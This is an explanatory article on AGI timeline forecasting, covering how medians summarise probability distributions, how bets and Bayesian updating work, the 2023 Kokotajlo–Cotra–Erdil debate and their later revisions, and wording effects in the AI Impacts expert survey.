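# AGI timelines: what median estimates tell us, and what a bet on AI replacing programmers would show

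## What a timeline estimate says and what a bet can test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another stated milestone will arrive. Some timelines concern transformative AI, which changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it is fully general. People usually quote a timeline as one year ("AGI by 2030") and argue over whether it is too early or too late. Neither side can check the answer until that year comes, so some of them forecast and bet on nearer milestones, especially AI taking over programmers' work.

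A full timeline estimate is a probability distribution. It gives each year a probability, say 4% for 2029 and 5% for 2030, with some probability left for the distant future and for never. Adding up the probabilities from now to the end of a given year gives the chance that the milestone will have happened by then. The single year that people quote summarises the distribution, and there is more than one way to choose it.

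### Median, mode and mean

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of happening. Similarly, the chance is 10% by the 10th percentile and 90% by the 90th, and the span between those two dates is the forecaster's 80% interval. The mode is the single most likely date. In timeline forecasts it usually falls before the median, because the probabilities tend to peak within a few years and then decline slowly over many decades.

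In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting AGI soon, considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks nearly everyone's distribution should be about this broad, and points out that a listener told "4 years" will hear something like "between 3 and 5 years".

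The mean, which many people first assume a timeline figure to be, is the average date weighted by probability. It has no usable value if the forecaster gives any probability to AGI never arriving, which could happen if a catastrophe or a permanent ban came first. "Never" has no date to include in the average. The mean is therefore undefined if "never" is left blank, and infinite if "never" is treated as infinitely far off, even when the forecaster gives it only 1% and puts the other 99% on next year.

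Very late dates distort the mean nearly as much. Metaculus is a website that pools volunteers' forecasts. In an older snapshot of its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was 2030, and 1.7% of the probability fell after the scale ended in December 2199. If that 1.7% were placed in the year 10,000 instead of the year 3000, the mean would rise by 119 years and the median would not change.

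Forecasters can rescue the mean by counting only the cases in which AGI does arrive. They can restrict the median in the same way, and then the figure answers a different question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiply through by the 80% and the chance by 2050 is 40%, and by 2065 it is 60%. The plain fifty-fifty date is therefore somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same expert.)

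The median year also depends on how the question defines AGI. The Institute's panel had to imagine a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. On Metaculus, at some point in 2026, the median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one, about three years later. We can't tell from the medians alone how much of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the Institute's experts comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters.

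### Two forecasters with the same median

Two hypothetical forecasters, Nora and Walt, agree on the definition of AGI and both have a median of 2035, but Nora's distribution is narrow and Walt's is wide.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Nora | Walt |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | under 1% | 8% |
| 2028 | 1% | 20% |
| 2031 | 10% | 35% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2039 | 90% | 60% |
| 2060 | over 99% | 75% |
| Ever | 100% | 85% |

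Walt and Nora both have a median estimate of 2035 for AGI. But Walt puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 20%, while Nora puts it at 1%. Walt's most likely year is 2028, seven years before his median. Nora's 80% interval runs from 2031 to 2039. Walt has no 80% interval because the cumulative probability in his column never reaches 90%.

Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and neither of them has learned anything else. Walt removes the 20% probability he had given to AGI by then and rescales the rest. His new median is the year his original column reached 60%, which is 2039. Over two years his median has slipped by four, even though he made no mistake and didn't change his mind about how AI develops. Nora's median hardly moves. A forecaster whose median keeps slipping may have been wrong all along or may have had a wide distribution, and we can't tell which from the medians alone.

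### What makes a milestone worth betting on

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast or bet has come true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define their terms, name a source, and plan for the source disappearing. They also include a test, which the site credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of whether a genuine clairvoyant could see the future and say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" would be hard even for a clairvoyant to answer, because nobody has settled how to tell one sort of AI goal from another.

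A date for AGI with no definition fails for the same reason. One of the nine predictions in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, reads in full "AGI 2027." The Report grades its predictions after a year, and the ten it graded in 2026 included two hits, three misses and five "partials". Predictions with numerical thresholds were easier to grade. The Report had predicted that a major retailer would report over 5% of online sales through AI agents and that spending on AI-agent advertising would reach $5 billion, and it graded this a clear miss. It graded a prediction that agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" a partial, because people had not broadly agreed that the candidate discoveries were significant.

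Even apparently concrete wording can turn out to be ambiguous near the deadline. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Towards the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle it.

The two sides of a bet must be able to agree on whether the milestone happened. The milestone must also be more probable under one view than under the other. If optimists and sceptics both expect next year's models to score higher on some test, a bet on that will have a clear outcome but won't help settle their disagreement.

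A proxy is a measurable milestone that stands in for something harder to measure. Some proxies are nearly perfect. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of using credible media reports to settle a bet on a presidential election. AI milestones are seldom such close proxies for what people care about.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how informative such questions are for a different long-range outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their belief. A question's "value of information" depends on both, so a question about an event that would shift belief a lot but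 will almost certainly not happen scores low.

Nine of the 13 interview-based questions scored higher than all ten of the popular AI questions taken from two forecasting platforms. One of the popular questions was Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, which by the forecasters' estimates would resolve 0.27% of their uncertainty about extinction. The best question, on AI causing large-scale deaths, would resolve 6.34%. These exact figures are weakly supported, because they come from only eight people, who gave some of their answers in under a minute. A Turing test might also be more informative about timelines than about extinction. Still, if even the best question leaves over nine-tenths of the uncertainty in place, no single milestone is likely to resolve much of it.

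The milestones people most want to know about are sometimes hard to define clearly. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that people would dispute for years whether anything had met such thresholds. Ord agreed that they were vague but saw no precise replacement that would serve the same purpose. He replied that it is easier to check whether AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but that the forecast then depends on the last 1%, which may be jobs that people keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. When AI can replace those jobs has little to do with when it becomes dangerous or transforms the economy.

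### From odds to probabilities, and from results to beliefs

At odds of 3:1 against an event, a bettor who stakes $1 on it wins $3 if it happens and loses the $1 if it doesn't. The bet breaks even on average if the event has a probability of 25%, because the bettor then wins $3 a quarter of the time and loses $1 the rest of the time. In general, odds of *a*:*b* against imply a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*).

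Nora and Walt have no reason to bet on AGI by 2035, since both put it at 50%, but they do have reason to bet on AGI by the end of 2028. Walt gives that a 20% chance, which corresponds to odds of 4:1 against, and Nora gives it 1%, or 99:1, so both expect to gain at any odds in between. If they settle on 9:1, Walt stakes $10 against Nora's $90. Walt expects to gain $10 on average (20% of $90, less 80% of $10), and Nora expects to gain $9. An onlooker learns only that Walt's probability is above 10% and Nora's is below it. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner whichever way the bet resolves, which is doubtful for bets on economic upheaval or catastrophe.

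How much should the result change the onlooker's mind? Bayes' rule answers this, and it is simplest with odds in favour of a hypothesis, so that 25% is now 1:3:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other.

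Suppose the onlooker starts out thinking Nora's and Walt's views equally credible, at odds of 1:1. If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, the likelihood ratio is 20% over 1%, or 20, so the odds become 20:1 for Walt, a probability of about 95%. If it doesn't arrive, Nora collects her $10, but this is only weak evidence that Walt was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 99% over 80%, or about 1.24 in Nora's favour, which raises the onlooker's confidence in her view only from 50% to about 55%.

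For a proxy, the evidence can be lopsided in the opposite direction, with a missed milestone telling us more than one that is met. Suppose someone with short timelines gives AI a 90% chance of replacing most programmers by some date, and someone with long timelines gives it 60%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an undecided onlooker's confidence in the short-timelines view rises from 50% to 60%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40% over 10%, or 4, and the onlooker's confidence in the long-timelines view rises from 50% to 80%. So before anyone treats a milestone as a test, both sides need to state their probabilities for the milestone as well as for AGI.

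What someone should believe after a bet also depends on what they believed before it. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000 and eye features that are ten times as common among people who have it. Seeing the features multiplies the odds of the condition by ten, but its probability is still only about 1 in 1,500. Similarly, someone who thought AGI very unlikely can lose a bet, update correctly, and still think it unlikely.

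### Why people want bets

Forecasts without numbers and dates are very hard to prove wrong. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. They also describe a familiar defence for forecasters in trouble, that the event is merely late and will happen eventually, which an AGI forecaster can repeat indefinitely. Their remedy includes "reputational bets", in which opposing camps commit in advance to predictions about the same result.

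Betting money penalises exaggeration. In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver, whose models favoured Barack Obama for re-election, offered a critic a bet, and the *New York Times*' public editor disapproved. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). In a later post, *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that a tax also reduces the supply of what is taxed, so people who may have to bet think more carefully before they speak.

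*Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes Noah Smith, another economics blogger, who objected that a bet may be a hedge, because its risk depends on what else the bettor owns. An engineer who expects AGI to end her career might bet that it will arrive soon as a kind of insurance, even at odds she thinks are slightly unfair. Tabarrok replies that most bets of this sort are hard to offset elsewhere, so they usually do reveal something about the bettor's beliefs.

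The economist Bryan Caplan concedes in *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, that one win proves little, and relies instead on records such as his own 14 wins out of 14 bets. A record is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the odds. Someone who backed only 90% favourites would have about a 23% chance of winning all 14. AGI arrives at most once, so a forecaster's record has to come from questions that resolve sooner.

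Three forecasters with very different median estimates debated AGI timelines in a dialogue, a survey collected estimates from AI researchers, and a group of forecasters wrote a detailed scenario around one early year. Others have bet, or offered to bet, on benchmark scores, on AI replacing machine-learning engineers, and on economic growth and catastrophe. One proposed milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

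## Three forecasters, one question and medians of 4, 13 and 40 years

Oliver Habryka's *AI Timelines* (2023) is a written debate between three forecasters who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo was then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Habryka moderated the three-hour debate in November 2023. His main question was when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

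The question is about what AI could do, and employers might not use it until much later. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, perhaps as many as ten, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them straight away.

The three forecasters disagreed less than their medians suggest. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord plots their full distributions together and points out that all three overlap a lot and have the same shape, stretched by different amounts. He thinks averaging them is a reasonable approach. The three also gave probabilities of 50%, 20% and 6% for "AGI by 2027", which average about 25%.

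### Why the medians differed

All three took seriously a family of models that forecast AI from computing power. Cotra had drafted a well-known one, and the researcher Tom Davidson had built another that accounted for early AI speeding up research on later AI. These models estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when a developer will have that much. They treat better algorithms as reducing the amount required.

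Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below Cotra's. He put less weight on comparisons with the human brain. He also doubted that tasks with slow feedback, such as running a company, would need vastly more training than tasks with fast feedback, such as balancing a broom. He thought developers could do nearly all the training on quick tasks and add a little on slow ones. The mix might be, say, 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. By the time of the debate, Cotra had come to largely agree with both points, but she still expected AI to need bigger models and more tinkering than he did. Kokotajlo remarked that they seemed to agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively.

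Some of the quantitative disagreement was about the next few years. AI companies had been spending so little on training that they could scale up quickly just by buying more chips. Cotra expected this rapid scaling to last three or four years, until a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars and further growth meant building more chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI could do 99% of remote jobs by then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would have moved her from 25% to 50%, and she pointed out that a difference that small is hard to argue about.

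Erdil questioned the models themselves. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back and think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. He would more or less agree with Cotra if the model was basically right, but if it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Giving half his weight to Cotra's distribution would by itself imply a 25% chance of AGI by 2036, and the other half of his probability could be spread over a century or more.

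Erdil used a mistake of his own to show how a solid-looking argument can leave something out. Cotra's report had used the computation that evolution performed as an upper bound on the computation needed to produce intelligence. Erdil accepted the bound and only later noticed that it ignored a selection effect, because anyone estimating how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must be on a planet where it did. The correction turned out not to matter, but he didn't know that when he accepted the bound.

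Cotra replied that nearly all the people who came closest to predicting when AI would get interesting had reasoned from computing power, and gave the roboticist Hans Moravec as an example. Erdil was less impressed because, as he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain by about 2010. If Cotra's median was right, Erdil reasoned, the wait from 1988 would be about twice as long as Moravec had said.

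They also disagreed about how much it mattered that AI was bad at unfamiliar tasks. Humans can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah. Cotra and Erdil both thought AI had nothing like this ability to transfer, and neither expected a large improvement in the next few years. Erdil had read reports that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, could do many impressive things but was hopeless at tic-tac-toe. He expected the AI of 2033 to have similarly bizarre gaps, which would stop it from replacing people in most jobs.

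Cotra thought developers could work around the problem by training an AI directly on machine-learning research until it was good at it in the way a grizzly bear is good at catching salmon. Such an AI might greatly speed up AI research without being able to learn much else, though she expected the gaps to cause many small problems. Real transfer would have given Erdil a reason to change his mind. He said he would probably move substantially towards the shorter timelines if, in 2025, he saw an AI trained only on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels become decent at its first first-person shooter after about an hour of play.

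The forecasters also differed in how much time they added for practical delays. The products that companies built on language models in 2023 were about what Cotra had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted a similar mistake. He had assumed that at least one company would vigorously pursue any fast way to build AGI. Hofstadter's law is that things always take longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil applied it by multiplying his estimates, while Kokotajlo added about three years.

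Kokotajlo didn't lengthen his trend-based forecast to allow for delays. He thought people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that extrapolating a trend is different, just as people don't halve the slope of a graph of solar power growth to be safe. He did lengthen the scenarios that depended on imagined steps. He could easily see AGI happening in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. He also assumed that governments and companies wouldn't slow AI down by more than a year. Cotra thought that almost any doubt about a forecast as short as four years pushes the date later. The same might be said of a 20-year forecast, but she could think of many more big, difficult changes to society that had taken 20 years than had taken four.

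Finally, Erdil was wary of arguments with extreme conclusions. Habryka had also asked when humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy as it did in 2023. Erdil said people could tell compelling stories both for and against this happening within 10 or 20 years, and he found it hard to judge how convincing either should be. He compared himself to a gambler who bets less than she would if she fully trusted her own model, because the market may be more accurate. Kokotajlo thought that how wild a conclusion sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true, and that building models and arguing over them works better. Erdil's caution also affected his answer about remote jobs, though less strongly.

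### Where Erdil's 40 years came from

In what Erdil called his median world, training runs would grow to between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ calculations in perhaps five to ten years and then run into supply constraints. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in five years. Individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year in ten years. The AI industry would be valuable in the way today's tech industry is, without transforming the economy, and engineers would gradually fix the systems' remaining flaws.

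Kokotajlo asked why ironing out the problems should take 30 years after 2030, and not 3 or 300. Erdil answered that 30 years was only his median. He gave a 1/3 chance of it taking more than 75 years and a 1/5 chance of more than 175. He said the median wasn't easy to justify because it was essentially "the betting odds I would accept based on intuition".

His distribution therefore had half its probability within 40 years, two-thirds within 75 and four-fifths within 175. Each year between the 40th and the 75th added about half a percentage point. If the rate was similar just before the 40th year, moving five points of probability from after the median to before it would make the median about ten years earlier. Intuition is unlikely to be accurate to within five points, so a median of 40 years is not meaningfully different from one of 30 or 50. Kokotajlo had put half his probability within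 four years, so the same five-point shift would probably have moved his median by less than a year.

### A scenario in six stages

Near the end of the debate, Kokotajlo described a future in six stages and asked everyone how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 after each one. The scenario ran about a year ahead of his own median. He later stressed that he had meant it as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

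| Stage | What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024: a company releases a better model than GPT-4, which can also operate a keyboard and mouse | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Third quarter of 2024: the model becomes a popular assistant that works in the background on its own | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025: a bigger model can play board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
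| 4 | Third quarter of 2025: many millions of people treat AI as a coworker, and there are claims that it has doubled the productivity of researchers at AI companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026: AI is heavily automating research at the company that built it, "basically doing all the work by itself" | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Third quarter of 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

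By stage 4 Kokotajlo's probability has risen by 40 percentage points, Cotra's by 55 and Erdil's by only 24, so Erdil seems to be the least moved by the evidence. Most of that impression comes from using percentages. The same answers look like this as odds in favour of AGI by 2027:

| | Odds at the start | Odds at stage 4 | Rise from start to stage 4 | Odds at stage 5 | Rise from stage 4 to stage 5 |
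|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1:1 | 9:1 | 9-fold | 19:1 | 2.1-fold |
| Cotra | 1:4 | 3:1 | 12-fold | 6.7:1 | 2.2-fold |
| Erdil | 1:16 | 1:2.3 | 6.7-fold | 19:1 | 44-fold |

Each rise is a likelihood ratio. Erdil thought the events up to stage 4 were about 7 times as likely if AGI was coming by 2027 as if it wasn't. Kokotajlo thought they were 9 times as likely, and Cotra 12 times. These ratios are similar, given how rough all three guesses were.

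Erdil and Kokotajlo weighed the evidence similarly, so the 60-point gap between them at stage 4 comes almost entirely from where they started. If Erdil had kept his starting probability but used Kokotajlo's likelihood ratio, he would have reached 36% at stage 4 instead of 30%. If he had kept his own ratio but started from Kokotajlo's 50%, he would have reached 87%.

Erdil's 44-fold rise at stage 5 is the exception. It is sensitive to rounding, since an answer of 90% instead of 95% would have made it 21-fold, but that would still be about ten times the rise in the others' odds. The gap arose because Erdil and Cotra had read the wording differently. Erdil took "doing all the work by itself" to mean that the AI did basically all the work of running an AI company, which he found hard to imagine without AGI. Cotra took it to mean that the AI did the research and engineering while humans managed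 it. On Cotra's reading, Erdil said, he would be far below 95% and might raise his stage 4 figure only slightly or not at all.

Erdil first read stage 5 as close to AGI already, so the others could learn little from his 95% about how he would react to evidence that fell short of it. On Cotra's reading, he would have stayed not far above 30%, and the three would have been about as far apart as at stage 4. A bet on the phrase could have ended in a dispute over whether the AI was really doing "all the work". One participant warned at the time that the stages were too vague to judge easily whether they had happened, and Kokotajlo and Erdil later considered a narrower bet on AI that could stand in for machine-learning engineers.

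Some of the early stages were also unclear. Playing a new board game well on the first try is much weaker evidence of transfer if the AI has trained on hundreds of similar games than if it has never seen one, and stage 3 doesn't specify which applies. Kokotajlo later judged that the world had reached roughly stage 4, a few months behind the scenario's dates. The third quarter of 2026 has since passed without stage 6 being reached.

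### How the forecasts changed

In early 2025 all three looked back at the debate. Kokotajlo still had a median of 2027. In 2024, performance on the benchmarks he cared about had improved faster than he expected, but big new models had arrived more slowly.

Cotra's timelines had shortened substantially. She had funded a set of tests that gave AI agents practical tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to reach the top scores in two to three years, but it now looked likely to take 1 to 1.5 years. She described her timelines as similar to, or slightly longer than, those of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He put himself halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, using a geometric mean, which for 13 and 4 years is about 7 years.

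She had overestimated progress in everyday use. She had expected an agent that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it herself before AI could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. She said her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if she had seen both that assistant and the faster progress on benchmarks.

Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30, or from about 2063 to 2055. By the rough calculation above, he would have needed to move only about five points of probability to do this. Both of his dated milestones were arriving early:

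| Milestone in Erdil's median world | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | about 2028 | AI reached gold standard in 2025 |
| An AI company earning around $30 billion a year | about 2033 | At least one had passed this level by July 2026 |

On the first, Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, adds that several AI systems got a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad. The figure for revenue follows from a count by Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which put OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $100 billion a year by July. One of them must have been at $50 billion or more. Erdil had allowed ten years for $30 billion, and it took less than three. (Todd's figure is annualised, meaning that it projects a recent rate of revenue over a full year.)

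Both predictions described a median world, which Erdil had warned was not very representative of the outcomes he thought possible. Missing both by so much is still good evidence that he underestimated the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about when AI will replace remote workers, because he never thought the ability to do olympiad mathematics was close to enough for that.

Erdil explained this in *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (2025), a podcast with his colleague Barnett, who had shorter timelines. They discuss whether Erdil should have changed his mind by more. Erdil thought his error about revenue was the more informative of the two, because the economy spends very little on mathematicians. Most jobs depend on carrying out simple tasks competently and changing plans when circumstances change, and he saw much slower progress at these skills. His example was Anthropic's model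 Claude, which had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave early in *Pokémon Red*, even though it had read many walkthroughs and could probably have told a stuck human player what to do.

Matthew Barnett asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way". If new evidence always shortens someone's timelines, they should be able to predict the next change and make it now. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his forecast often enough to infer a bias. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but he soon shortened his timelines again. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance of it within 10.

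This time Erdil supported his number with calculations. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, would reach that much revenue in seven or eight years if its revenue kept multiplying at its earlier pace. But he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation.

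The 20 years came from a second estimate. Erdil argued that AI was no better than people at turning computation into economic value, so it would overtake human work only when the world's AI chips could do at least as much computation as all human brains together. He calculated that, at the current rate of improvement in chips and with $10 trillion a year to spend, the world could have about ten times that much computing power in 20 years. The tenfold margin is generous, but he was unsure whether AI would use computation more or less efficiently than brains do.

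The argument depends heavily on the slowdown, since he says simple extrapolation gives about eight years. In early 2025 he put the whole AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. About 15 months later, by Todd's count, two companies alone had reached $100 billion, so their growth, at least, had not yet slowed. Erdil's evidence from video games is also dated. In May 2026 a newer Claude model finished *Pokémon Red* after several months of play, and in June another finished the similar *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to the pace of a typical ten-year-old.

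The internet is full of guides to both games, so neither result is the test of transfer that Erdil agreed to in 2023. Cotra had picked *Slay the Spire 2* for her own forecasts partly because there was less to memorise about it. In one project, agents with software tailored to that game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up.

By then Erdil had left Epoch AI. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as a founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, still cites his 20-year median, which it gives as 2045, as its example of a long timeline.

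Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found in 2026 that her new forecasts were too cautious. In January, her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that a new model had scored about 12 hours by March, and she was guessing over 100 hours by December. She still gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all of AI research and development by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

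In August she checked ten of her January predictions and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Its progress was well ahead of schedule in mathematics but only about on schedule in organising events. She thought AI was very clearly far from planning a wedding by itself, and expected poor reliability and judgement to be the obstacle. She had emphasised the same kind of friction in 2023.

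In November, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI research makes overall progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and from her reading of a METR investigation, Anthropic had already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is not a new median for remote jobs, but it is much shorter than the 13 years she gave in 2023.

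The same investigation changed Kokotajlo's forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, expect AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). This is the nearest equivalent to Habryka's question, and the range includes the 50% that Kokotajlo gave in 2023 for about the same date.

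## The survey of AI researchers: how wording moved the median, and how nearer forecasts fared

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil were specialists in forecasting AI. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI collects the views of a much larger group, the researchers who publish at the field's leading conferences. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had published in the previous year at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. They caution that the respondents are experts in AI research but may have no special skill at forecasting its progress.

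About 15% of those invited took part, which would matter if people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Grace (2025) defends the survey's methods in *FAQ*. She points out that the invitations didn't reveal the topic, that her team offered payment to attract people with no particular interest in it, and that the expected response rate for past surveys with over 20,000 invitations was around 10%. Withholding the topic and offering payment were good precautions, but the survey's larger problems come from how people answered the questions and how the team combined the answers.

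### From three answers to one curve

Each researcher in the survey gave three numbers for each milestone rather than drawing a probability distribution. Half estimated the chance that the milestone would be feasible within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Grace and her colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. For each future year, they averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves. The survey's "median" is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It is not the median researcher's date, though people often describe it that way.

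Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data, replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, and the pooled result barely changed. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and some of the fits were terrible. One respondent had put a 90% chance on a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

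The median forecast depended heavily on the format of the question. For machines that outperform people at every task, the pooled median was 17 years away among researchers asked for years and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so the difference comes from the format and not from who answered. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

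The way a question is asked has shifted the median in other surveys too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an extreme case from the Institute's earlier work on the risk of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they saw examples of other unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

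### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point when someone could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

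The pooled median was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

This is a strange result. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any job. Full automation of occupations should therefore come at the same time or earlier, and the researchers put it 69 years later. There was a similar gap in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covered the 2016 round, and it has appeared in every round since:

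| Round | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. One is that only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those who expected a war or another catastrophe would give later dates when asked about occupations.

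A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the main explanation. The pooled chance for tasks reached 50% in 2047, while the chance for occupations reached only 20% by about 2051. If disruption accounted for the whole difference, researchers would have to think there was about a 60% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation by mid-century (since 40% of 50% is 20%), which seems far too high.

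The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all of them. The most common answers were jobs in the category "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers compared with 49 for management. So in late 2023, many AI researchers thought work much like their own would be among the last that machines could do.

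Researchers may also have misread one of the questions. "Occupation" might have made them think of physical work, and "task" of computer work. Or they might have given the date when employers would replace everyone, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. In either case, the 2116 figure would partly reflect something other than what AI can do. AI Impacts could test some of these explanations by leaving out the list of occupations for a random half of respondents, or by adding the assumption about disruption to both questions.

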